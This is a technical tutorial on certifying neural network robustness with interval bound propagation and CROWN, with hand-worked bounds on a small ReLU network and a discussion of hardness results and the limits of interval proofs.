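# Interval bound propagation and CROWN: proving that a neural network's prediction cannot change

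## What must be proved, and a small network to prove it on

Interval bound propagation (IBP) and CROWN compute guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output when its input can vary within a given set. IBP computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, working forward through the network layer by layer. CROWN, which appeared in 2018, bounds the output by linear functions of the input. Researchers apply both mainly to classifiers, networks that assign an input such as an image to one of several classes. If the bounds guarantee that the predicted class scores higher than every other class for all inputs in the set, this proves that no input in the set can change the prediction.

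Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ very slightly from an ordinary one but are classified differently. Even networks with excellent test scores have many of them. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier in the standard way on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 0.65% of the test images. When they let an attack algorithm shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 27.72%. At two tenths, it rose to 99.57%.

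### The margin and the perturbation set

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, which gives the pre-activations z = Wx + b. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each pre-activation and passes the result to the next layer. The most common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, the next layer's input is h = ReLU(z). The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

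The *perturbation set* is the set of inputs over which the guarantee must hold. Usually it contains every input whose coordinates all lie within a radius ε of the matching coordinates of one given input. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets all 784 pixels increase or decrease independently by up to 0.1.

The *margin* m(x) is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score at the input x. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is above zero, so we must prove that, for every rival class, the minimum of m(x) over the whole perturbation set is above zero. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such minima. A single input in the set with a negative margin would disprove the claim. Gowal and colleagues subtract the true class's score from the rival's and require that the maximum not exceed zero. The two conditions are equivalent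 except when scores tie exactly or the network misclassifies the original image.

### The running example

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to solve by hand, and already awkward enough to tell the methods apart. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie within ε of the centre (0.5, 0). The rest is:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- m = h1 − h2 + 1

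The score of the predicted class is h1 + 1, and the score of the other class is h2. At the centre, z1 and z2 are both 0.5, so h1 and h2 cancel and m = 1.

The true minimum of m is 1 − 2ε for every ε. ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so |ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)| ≤ |a − b| for any two numbers a and b. Here z1 − z2 = 2·x2, which lies between −2ε and 2ε, so h1 − h2 ≥ −2ε and m ≥ 1 − 2ε. The input (0.5 + ε, −ε) reaches this bound, since it gives z1 = 0.5 and z2 = 0.5 + 2ε.

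That number stays above zero until ε = 0.5, where the input (1.0, −0.5) produces a tie. Beyond 0.5, some inputs change the prediction. For example, at ε = 0.52 the input (1.0, −0.52) gives z1 = 0.48, z2 = 1.52 and m = −0.04. The *certified radius* of a method is the largest ε for which the method proves that the prediction cannot change. On this network no correct method can have a certified radius above 0.5, and the gap between a method's radius and 0.5 measures how conservative the method is.

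The derivation was easy because we could see that x1 enters z1 and z2 in the same way and cancels in their difference. In a network with thousands of neurons, such cancellations are impossible to spot by eye, so an algorithm has to find them.

### Failed attacks

An obvious way to test the claim is to search for a counterexample. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point of the perturbation set, takes a small step in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, moves back into the set if the step left it, and repeats. If PGD reaches an input with a negative margin, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If PGD finds no such input, that is only weak evidence for the claim, because the search may have missed one.

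PGD can miss a counterexample even on this small network. At ε = 0.52 the prediction can change, but PGD fails to find an input that changes it if it starts at the corner (−0.02, 0.52) and takes short steps, say 0.01. At that corner, z1 = 0.5 and z2 = −0.54, so h2 is zero and m = 1.5. Lowering either input would lower m, but x1 is already at its lower limit, so only x2 moves. Once x2 drops just below 0.02, both pre-activations are negative, both neurons output zero, and the margin is flat at 1. The gradient there is zero, so the attack stops far from the inputs with a negative margin.

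Another starting point would have done better, which is why practitioners restart the attack several times. Restarts help, but they don't prove that the network is robust. Gowal and colleagues show a small convolutional network (one whose layers slide the same few weights across the image) that looked robust at ε = 0.1 on an image of an eight. With 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst input they found as an "eight". Exhaustive search then found an input within the same radius that the network classified as a "two". They add that Vincent Tjeng and colleagues had also seen PGD miss the worst case.

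Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that people usually evaluate a network on a finite sample of the inputs that a requirement covers. The untested inputs can vastly outnumber the tested ones, and some of them may be common in deployment.

### The cost of exact answers

No program can try infinitely many inputs one by one. What it can exhaust is the on/off patterns of the ReLU neurons. Decide for every neuron whether it is on (z ≥ 0 and h = z) or off (z ≤ 0 and h = 0), and the network becomes a linear function. Minimising a linear function under linear constraints is a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard algorithms solve quickly. The small network has four patterns:

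| h1 | h2 | Margin | How low it can go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 1 + 2·x2 | 1 − 2ε |
| on | off | 1 + z1 | never below 1 |
| off | on | 1 − z2 | never below 1 − 2ε |
| off | off | 1 | 1 |

(When only h2 is on, z2 = z1 − 2·x2 with z1 ≤ 0, so z2 is at most 2ε.) The smallest value is 1 − 2ε, which matches the argument from slopes.

Two neurons make four cases, and n neurons make up to 2ⁿ. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, which make up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm, also called Reluplex, avoids nearly all of them. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programmes, by letting a ReLU's output temporarily not match its input and repairing these mismatches one at a time.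 It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after that neuron has needed five repairs. It also keeps tightening the limits on every variable, which can show that a neuron is always on or always off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

Reluplex was still slow. For one of the five inputs tested, it took 6 seconds to prove that the network's advice to the aircraft was constant within a radius of 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. For another input, it found a change of advice at 0.05 in 24 seconds and needed 609 seconds to rule one out at 0.025. Reluplex was also run on all 45 networks to check one safety property. It finished on 41 of them, which took four and a half days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.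 These networks, with 300 neurons each, are also much smaller than the three that Gowal and colleagues used for most of their image experiments, which have between 8,300 and 230,000.

Cleverer algorithms can help, but there is reason to expect some cases to stay hard. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether some permitted input leads to an output of a stated kind is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed solution is quick to check, that finding one is as hard as for any problem with that feature, and that no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable in the worst case. Their argument turns a logical formula into a network. Inputs of 0 and 1 stand for false and true. Then 1 − a computes "not a", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes the clause "a or b or c". Adding up the results for all the clauses counts how many hold, so the output can reach the full count exactly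 when the formula can be true. Deciding whether such a formula can be true is called 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the proof was faulty but the claim was correct. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a component that forces each one to be close to 0 or 1, but the original component also allows every value in between. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The original proof also failed to show that a solution can be checked quickly, since it might be a number with far too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead check the on/off pattern of the neurons. This approach also shows that the problem is tractable when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

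Simplifying the architecture does not remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard for networks with one layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, if they may be deep. These hardness results concern the worst case. Many individual questions are easy, and in the aircraft experiments the splits were nested to a depth far below 300.

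IBP and CROWN reduce computation by finding a lower bound on the minimum instead of its exact value. The bound is *sound*, meaning that it is never above the true minimum, so a proof that relies on it is never wrong. At ε = 0.4, the true minimum of the small network's margin is 0.2. A lower bound of 0.1 would be sound and would prove the property. A bound of −0.3 would also be sound, but it would be too low to prove the property. A bound of 0.25 would be unsound because the margin can fall to 0.2.

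A case is *undecided* when a sound bound on the margin is not above zero and nobody has found an input that changes the prediction. The prediction in an undecided case may still be constant, as it is for the small network at ε = 0.4, which the bound of −0.3 would leave undecided.

A method is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. Reluplex is complete. IBP and CROWN on their own are not: as Singh and colleagues put it for incomplete verifiers in general, they can fail to prove something true, but what they do prove holds. (Strictly, all this assumes exact arithmetic. Reluplex computes in floating point for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.)

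In practice, a complete solver can run out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave one ten minutes per image on a small MNIST network that had already been trained with provability as a goal. Of 10,000 test images, it timed out on 3 at ε = 0.1, 18 at ε = 0.2 and 58 at ε = 0.3. After a timeout, they tried a coarser method and counted the image as a failure if that did not decide it either. This can make a network look worse than it is but never better.

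### A constant answer and a correct one

A positive minimum proves that the prediction is constant over the perturbation set, but not that it is correct. Singh and colleagues mention the extreme case of a classifier that assigns the same class to every input, which is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy. A more useful measure is *verified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a method proves that the prediction cannot change within ε.

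Even verified accuracy assumes that the correct class is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. This is reasonable for most images at small radii, but not for all. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran αβ-CROWN, a verifier that adds case splitting to CROWN's bounds, and examined the "counterexamples" it produced. For one digit labeled 0, the verifier found a nearby image that the network classifies as 6, and the image does look like a 6. A network proved to output 0 everywhere in the perturbation set would also classify this image as 0, which would be hard to defend.

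To estimate how often this happens, Afzal and colleagues had nine other classifiers vote on each counterexample and accepted every label with at least three votes. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, the network's label was accepted in 48 of 695 cases, or 6.9%. They then checked all 695 images by hand and judged 13 of the 48 labels to be real errors and 44 of the other 647 to be defensible. That makes 79 defensible labels, or 11.4%. (Their paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match these counts.) The same check on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, found 35 defensible labels out of 615, or 5.7%. The exact rates deserve little weight because they judged the images themselves, for only one network per collection, but it is hard to dispute that such images exist.

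They change the property and leave the prover mostly unchanged. An input now counts as a violation only if the network gives it a label outside the set that the voting classifiers accept for the original image. With this looser requirement, αβ-CROWN completed proofs for 307 of the MNIST images, up from 294.

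## Interval bounds, from interval arithmetic to neural networks

IBP applies interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range certain to contain it. Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) is the standard early reference. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Negating a range changes the signs of its ends and swaps them, so −[a, b] = [−b, −a]. Multiplying a range by a positive number multiplies both ends by that number. Mathematicians have used such calculations in proofs, including Warwick Tucker's 2002 solution of the 14th problem on Stephen Smale's list of open questions.

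*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates the drawback with an example. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0, but the rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because they treat the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. Nearly all of the looseness in IBP's bounds arises in this way.

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of such reasoning for computer programs, called abstract interpretation. The analyst tracks a simple shape, such as a box, that encloses every value the variables could have, instead of running the program on one input. Each operation in the program needs a counterpart that takes a shape and returns another containing every value the operation could produce from it. A neural network is an easy program to analyze this way because it consists of additions, multiplications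 by constants and activation functions.

Interval bounds reached neural network verification in 2017, when Reluplex used them to shorten its exact search. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) credits Timon Gehr and colleagues with applying abstract interpretation to neural networks in the 2018 system AI2. Matthew Mirman, Gehr and Martin Vechev followed in 2018 with DiffAI, which uses the enclosing shapes of abstract interpretation during training. Gowal and colleagues then found that plain boxes could outperform more elaborate shapes if the network is trained to keep the boxes tight.

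### The algorithm

There are two ways to describe a box. One is by its ends, l and u, and the other is by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. Each neuron has its own l, u, μ and r. IBP switches between the two descriptions as it moves through the network:

1. Set the centre to the given input and the radius to ε in every coordinate.
2. At an affine layer with weights W and biases b, compute the new centre Wμ + b and the new radius |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed.
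3. Convert to ends, l = μ − r and u = μ + r. These are the *pre-activation bounds*, the limits on the number that enters each activation function.
4. Apply the activation function to both ends, convert back to centre and radius, and repeat from step 2 until the last layer.
5. Read off the lower end of the margin, which settles the case if it is above zero.

The radius rule gives the furthest each neuron's pre-activation can move from its centre. If a neuron's inputs shift by d1, d2 and so on, its pre-activation shifts by w1·d1 + w2·d2 + …. Each input shift is at most its radius in size, so the sum is largest when every shift is as big as possible and has the same sign as its weight. The maximum is |w1|·r1 + |w2|·r2 + …, which is one entry of |W|r. The biases move the centre but don't change the radius.

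Step 4 works because the usual activation functions, including ReLU, never decrease, so the smallest and largest inputs give the smallest and largest outputs. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) works through a single neuron σ(x1 + 0.5·x2), where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0.6 and 1, the sum lies between 0.3 and 1.5, so the output lies between σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574 and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.818. These limits are exact because each input occurs only once. For an activation function that decreases in places, step 4 would need the function's true minimum and maximum between l and u, which may be harder to find.

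### The small network

In the running example, the first layer computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The centre (0.5, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the radius (ε, ε) becomes (2ε, 2ε). Both neurons therefore have the pre-activation bounds 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε.

Up to ε = 0.25, the lower bound is not negative. Both neurons are then *stable*, meaning that their pre-activation bounds show each of them to be always on or always off (here, always on). ReLU changes nothing, and the lowest margin that IBP can find for h1 − h2 + 1 pairs the lowest h1 with the highest h2:

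(0.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) + 1 = 1 − 4ε.

When ε exceeds 0.25, the bounds on each neuron's input include both negative and positive values, and the neurons are called *unstable*. ReLU raises the lower bound of h1 to zero, so the lower bound on the output becomes 0 − (0.5 + 2ε) + 1 = 0.5 − 2ε.

| ε | IBP's lower bound | True minimum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | proved |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | proved |
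| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.40 | undecided |
| 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.20 | undecided |

The bound reaches zero at ε = 0.25, so IBP's certified radius is 0.25, half of the true 0.5.

### Soundness and cost

The proof that IBP is sound shows, layer by layer, that for every input x in the perturbation set, each layer's values lie inside the box that IBP computed for that layer. This holds for the input layer because the first box is the perturbation set. Suppose it holds for some layer. If the next operation is affine, the argument about shifts shows that no neuron can leave its new range. If it is a non-decreasing activation function σ, then l ≤ z ≤ u implies σ(l) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(u). In both cases the claim holds for the next layer, and so on to the margin. Wang and colleagues state the same fact as a theorem, that a network's outputs on a box always lie within the range that interval analysis computes.

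IBP's guarantee, like Reluplex's, assumes exact arithmetic. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements IBP in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and makes the assumptions about rounding explicit.

In each layer, IBP does two matrix multiplications, Wμ and |W|r, where an ordinary forward pass does one, and it applies the activation function twice. Gowal and colleagues therefore estimate that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes, plus a slight overhead for the conversions. For the affine step, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) instead splits W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻, and computes the lower end as W⁺l + W⁻u + b and the upper end as W⁺u + W⁻l + b. This gives the same results but takes four multiplications instead of two.

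IBP's running time, unlike Reluplex's, does not depend on the radius or on the number of unstable neurons. With ten classes, IBP can also use the same hidden-layer boxes for all nine margins.

### Why the bounds are coarse

The affine step gives each neuron the tightest bounds the incoming box allows, but different neurons reach their limits at different inputs. In the small network, z1 is lowest at the input (0.5 − ε, −ε), and z2 is highest at (0.5 + ε, −ε). IBP's bound combines these two extremes, although they require different values of x1. The only input that gives both z1 = 0.5 − 2ε and z2 = 0.5 + 2ε is (0.5, −2ε), which lies outside the perturbation set.

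The possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a square standing on one corner. IBP replaces it with the upright square around it, which has twice the area. No permitted input produces the pairs in the added half, and the worst margin over the larger square occurs at one of those pairs, in a corner.

Something similar happens at every layer. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, call it the wrapping effect, a term they take from Moore's later work. They consider a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. Rotation does not change the square's size, but the upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long. The next layer rotates this larger box, and the upright box around it is √2 times as long again. After eight layers the true square is back where it started, but the sides of IBP's box are 16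 times too long.

If every ReLU in the network is on, the layers' weight matrices multiply. For an input of radius r, the true radius of the output is then |W_K ⋯ W_2·W_1|·r, whereas IBP computes |W_K| ⋯ |W_2|·|W_1|·r. Positive and negative paths through the network can cancel in the first formula, but IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so every path adds to the total. For the small network's margin, the signed product is (1, −1)·W_1 = (0, 2), so the influence of x1 cancels and the true radius is 2ε. IBP's product is (2, 2), which gives a radius of 4ε.

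If no weight were negative, including those in the margin, the lowest corner of the input box would give every neuron its lowest value at once, and IBP would be exact. Real networks have weights of both signs, and the excess width of the bounds can compound quickly. Suppose each neuron has 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, an ordinary size for a layer that wide. If the inputs have intervals of equal radius, each layer multiplies that radius by 10, and five such layers with all neurons on multiply it by 100,000.

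ReLU slows this growth because it never widens a range and sometimes shortens one. At ε = 0.4, it shortens the range [−0.3, 1.3] to [0, 1.3]. This shortening is why the gap between IBP's bound and the true minimum in the small network grows as 2ε at first and then stays at 0.5. In practice, ReLU seldom slows the growth enough. Le and colleagues say that IBP's bounds often become vacuous on deep networks, and Mirman and colleagues report that for ordinarily trained networks, only a small percentage of the images that resist attack are verifiable.

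A box can also lose information before the first layer. Le and colleagues study a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. Imperfect knowledge of the radio channel rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle. If each coordinate gets its own interval, the perturbation set includes impossible cases in which the symbols rotate by different amounts. When they instead described the rotation by the two coordinates of a single complex number, the median bound on their largest network's reconstruction error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. With angle errors of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases they could certify rose from 19 to 192. They used a tighter method than IBP for the layers, so this gain came from the description of the input.

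### Merging the last layer with the margin

Running IBP through to the class scores and subtracting the rival's highest score from the predicted class's lowest gives a looser bound on the margin than necessary, because both scores depend on the same hidden neurons and bounding them separately ignores that connection. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by bounding the margin directly. The last layer is affine and the margin is a difference of two of its outputs, so the margin is also an affine function of the last hidden layer. They compute the weights of that function first, then apply the interval rules to it once.

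In the small network this makes no difference, because the predicted class's score, h1 + 1, and the rival's, h2, share no neurons. If the scores were instead h1 + h2 + 1 and 2·h2, the margin would still be h1 − h2 + 1. At ε = 0.2, h1 and h2 both range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the predicted class would score at least 1.2 and the rival at most 1.8. Bounding the scores separately would give a lower bound of −0.6 on the margin, which leaves the case undecided. Subtracting first cancels one h2 and gives a lower bound of 0.2, as before.

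In general, let c be the vector that gives the difference of two scores, and let W be the weights of the last layer. Bounding the scores separately subtracts |c|·|W|·r from the margin at the centre of the box, while merging c with W first subtracts |c·W|·r, which is never more. Merging takes almost no extra computation, but it works only for the last layer. Earlier layers have activation functions between them, so their matrices cannot be merged.

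### What intervals can prove

Networks that compute the same function can get different IBP bounds. For ε up to 0.25, both neurons of the small network are always on, so its margin equals 1 + 2·x2 throughout the perturbation set. IBP would give the exact bound, 1 − 2ε, for a network that computed 1 + 2·x2 directly. Baader and colleagues give another example with two ReLU networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Over this interval, interval analysis returns a range of 0 to 1.5 for one network and the correct range of 0 to 1 for the other.

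This raises the question of whether every useful function has some network that suits intervals. Baader and colleagues prove that it does, in the following sense. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set C, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network N such that for every box B in C,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and N#(B) is the output range that IBP computes for N. The ends of IBP's range are within δ of l and u, and the same network N achieves this for every box B. (If u − l is less than 2δ, the left-hand range is empty and only the right-hand condition matters.) When B is a single point, this is the classical universal approximation theorem, which states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

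The construction has to keep errors from accumulating. Baader and colleagues cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and build a subnetwork for each. Each subnetwork outputs 1 where f is well above its slice and 0 where f is well below it, so adding all the outputs and multiplying by δ/2 approximately rebuilds f. To do this, the subnetwork computes a sum v of many local bumps on a grid, and IBP's range for v could be very wide, say from 1 to 40. The subnetwork then computes 1 − ReLU(1 − v), which replaces every v above 1 with 1, so the range shrinks to exactly 1. Each slice therefore contributes an error no larger than its height, and only four slices contribute any error, two for each end of the range.

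Wang and colleagues extend the theorem beyond ReLU to activation functions they call squashable. A function is squashable if it, or some combination of copies of it, never decreases and levels off at a different value on each side. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) levels off at 0 and 1.

The theorem also applies to classifiers. Suppose that f assigns one class when its value is below 0.5 and the other class otherwise. Suppose also that, within ε of each input in a set M, its prediction is constant and its value never equals 0.5. Then some network makes the same predictions on M, and IBP proves that each prediction is constant within ε of its input. The proof sets δ below the smallest distance between f and 0.5 over all these neighbourhoods, which is above zero when M is finite.

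These theorems establish that suitable networks exist, but they don't give a practical way to build them. The constructions place bumps on a grid over the whole input space, and for a 784-pixel image, a grid with only two cells per pixel has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Wang and colleagues show that for a network whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1, finding the output range to within δ is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) for every δ below ½. At δ = ½, the answer "from ½ to ½" is always accurate enough. A fast method for converting any network into one with tight interval bounds would solve this problem, because we could convert the network, run IBP on the result and read off the range. Such a method therefore cannot exist unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms.

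### What intervals cannot prove

Mirman and colleagues prove a limit on interval analysis that holds for ReLU networks of any size and shape. They take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with 0 in the positive class and the other two in the negative class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can keep its prediction constant within distance ε of each point, for every ε below 1. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, does this. They show that there is no ReLU network for which interval analysis can prove this property at all three points for every ε below 1.

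For the network 1 − |x|, IBP certifies a radius of 0.5 at x = 0 instead of the true radius of 1. When x lies between −ε and ε, IBP lets ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both reach ε, although one of them is always zero. The lower bound on the output is therefore 1 − 2ε.

Other networks do better, but none reaches 1. Any network that meets the requirement must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, IBP's range for some closed interval strictly between them contains that output. So some closed interval inside (−1, 1) has a range containing 0. That interval fits inside [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1. Enlarging an input interval never removes values from IBP's range, so the range for [−ε, ε] also contains 0 and the proof fails at that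 ε.

This does not contradict the approximation theorems, because it matters whether one fixes the radius or the network first. Let s(v) be a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as v goes from −½ to ½, which a ReLU network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(v + ½)). IBP is exact for this ramp, since v occurs only once. Now consider the classifier

s(k(x + 1)) − s(k(x − 1)) − ½,

which switches sign at −1 and 1, more steeply for larger k. Working through the interval rules shows that IBP proves all three predictions constant for every ε below 1 − 1/(4k). With k = 5 that is 0.95, and with k = 50 it is 0.995. For any radius below 1 there is a steep enough network, as the approximation theorems promise, but each network has its own radius at which the proof fails.

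As ε approaches 1, the neighbourhoods approach the places where the output is 0, so the smallest margin shrinks towards zero. A single network has a single error allowance δ, so at some radius the margin falls below δ. Wang and colleagues prevent this by fixing ε and requiring f to stay away from its threshold.

A second theorem of Mirman and colleagues applies even when the radius is well below the limit, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The points are spaced 2 apart, their labels alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must output each label exactly. Interval bounds cannot prove radius α for all the points if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them, which means nine or more for α = 0.5 and 25 or more for α = 0.1. One hidden layer is still enough to classify any finite set of points on a line robustly if no interval proof is required.

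The reason is again that IBP ignores cancellation. A ReLU neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x. Suppose a network fits a zigzag through the points using such neurons, each changing the slope by 2. At the k-th point, about k neurons are on. Their slopes nearly cancel in the network's output, which still has a slope of 1 or −1, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets roughly 2k. The theorem shows that no other arrangement of neurons in one hidden layer avoids this problem. The ramp classifier avoids it by clipping, which requires a second hidden layer.

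Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for poor progress in practice. In 2021, they put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly 60%, compared with more than 95% for ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem only weakly supports that explanation, because it excludes only radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between points of different classes. A suitable network exists for any fixed smaller radius. The gap seems at least as likely to come from the difficulty of finding such a network and the size it might need.

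## CROWN replaces intervals with linear functions (2018)

IBP keeps only a range for each neuron, so it misses cancellations such as that of x1 in the small network. CROWN keeps them, at least in part, by bounding the margin with a linear function of the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. CROWN takes more computation than IBP but usually gives much tighter bounds.

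Affine layers need no approximation, because substituting one linear function into another gives a linear function (here "linear" allows a constant term). Activation functions are nonlinear, so CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines.

### Two lines around a ReLU

A *linear relaxation* of an activation function is a pair of straight lines, one below the function and one above it, over the range its input can take. That range runs from l to u, the pre-activation bounds.

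For a stable ReLU neuron, both lines coincide with the function itself, so the relaxation adds no error.

An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The upper line joins the two ends:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

No valid upper line can be lower than this one anywhere between l and u, because a valid line must pass on or above both ends and therefore stays on or above the line joining them.

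There is more choice for the lower line, because h ≥ az holds for any slope a between 0 and 1. When z is positive, h equals z, and az is at most z because a is at most 1. When z is negative, h equals 0, and az is at most 0 because a is not negative.

CROWN picks the slope a that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area consists of two triangles, one of size a·l²/2 to the left of zero and one of size (1 − a)·u²/2 to the right. Their total is linear in a, so it is smallest at an endpoint, with a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This gives the bound h ≥ z for a neuron whose range is mostly positive and h ≥ 0 for one whose range is mostly negative.

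In the small network at ε = 0.3, both neurons have l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. The upper line gives h ≤ (11/12)(z + 0.1) and the lower line gives h ≥ z. The region between the lines has an area of 0.06. IBP allows any output from 0 to 1.1 for every z in the range, a rectangle with an area of 1.32.

### Curved activation functions

Zhang and colleagues designed CROWN to handle activation functions besides ReLU, such as sigmoid and tanh. Both are S-shaped curves that bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, and tanh is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1. CROWN builds its linear bounds for them from chords, which join two points on the curve, and tangents, which touch it at one point.

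- If l ≥ 0, the curve bends downwards over the whole range. The chord between its ends is the lower line, and a tangent at any point of the range can serve as the upper line.
- If u ≤ 0, the curve bends upwards, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point d to the right of zero. If d would lie beyond u, the chord between the two ends is the upper line instead. The lower line mirrors this, starting at the right end and touching the curve to the left of zero.

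The touching point d must satisfy σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l), where σ′ is the slope of the curve. This equation has no closed-form solution, so CROWN finds d by binary search. For tanh between −1 and 1, d is about 0.46 and the upper line is about 0.816z + 0.055. The lower line is about 0.816z − 0.055 by symmetry. The two lines are about 0.11 apart at every z, whereas IBP's output range is −0.76 to 0.76.

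Checking such a line is easier than finding it. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so four comparisons are enough. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a cryptographic system that lets a network's owner prove a CROWN bound to an outsider without revealing the weights. The owner finds the lines privately and proves only that they are valid.

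The same approach works for any operation that has linear bounds. Suppose a network multiplies two quantities p and q with lower limits l_p and l_q. Since (p − l_p)(q − l_q) cannot be negative, expanding it gives

pq ≥ l_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·l_q,

which is linear in p and q. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use bounds of this kind to analyse a neural controller together with the equations of the machine it steers.

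### Substituting backwards

With a pair of lines for every neuron, CROWN works from the margin back to the input:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, by merging the last layer with the margin as in IBP.
2. Replace each output h with one of its two lines. If h has a positive coefficient, use the lower line. If it has a negative coefficient, use the upper line.
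3. Replace each pre-activation z with its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.
5. Compute the minimum of the resulting linear function over the perturbation set.

The sign matters in step 2 because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. A lower bound on −h, for example, requires an upper bound on h.

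For the small network at ε = 0.3, the starting point is m = h1 − h2 + 1. The coefficient of h1 is positive, so h1 becomes z1. The coefficient of h2 is negative, so h2 becomes (11/12)(z2 + 0.1). This gives

m ≥ z1 − 0.917·z2 + 0.908.

Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 gives

m ≥ 0.083·x1 + 1.917·x2 + 0.908.

At the centre (0.5, 0) the right-hand side is 0.95. Moving each input by 0.3 in the worse direction lowers it by 0.3 × (0.083 + 1.917) = 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.35 throughout the perturbation set. The true minimum margin is 0.40. Because the CROWN bound is positive, it proves that the prediction cannot change, which IBP's bound of −0.10 left undecided.

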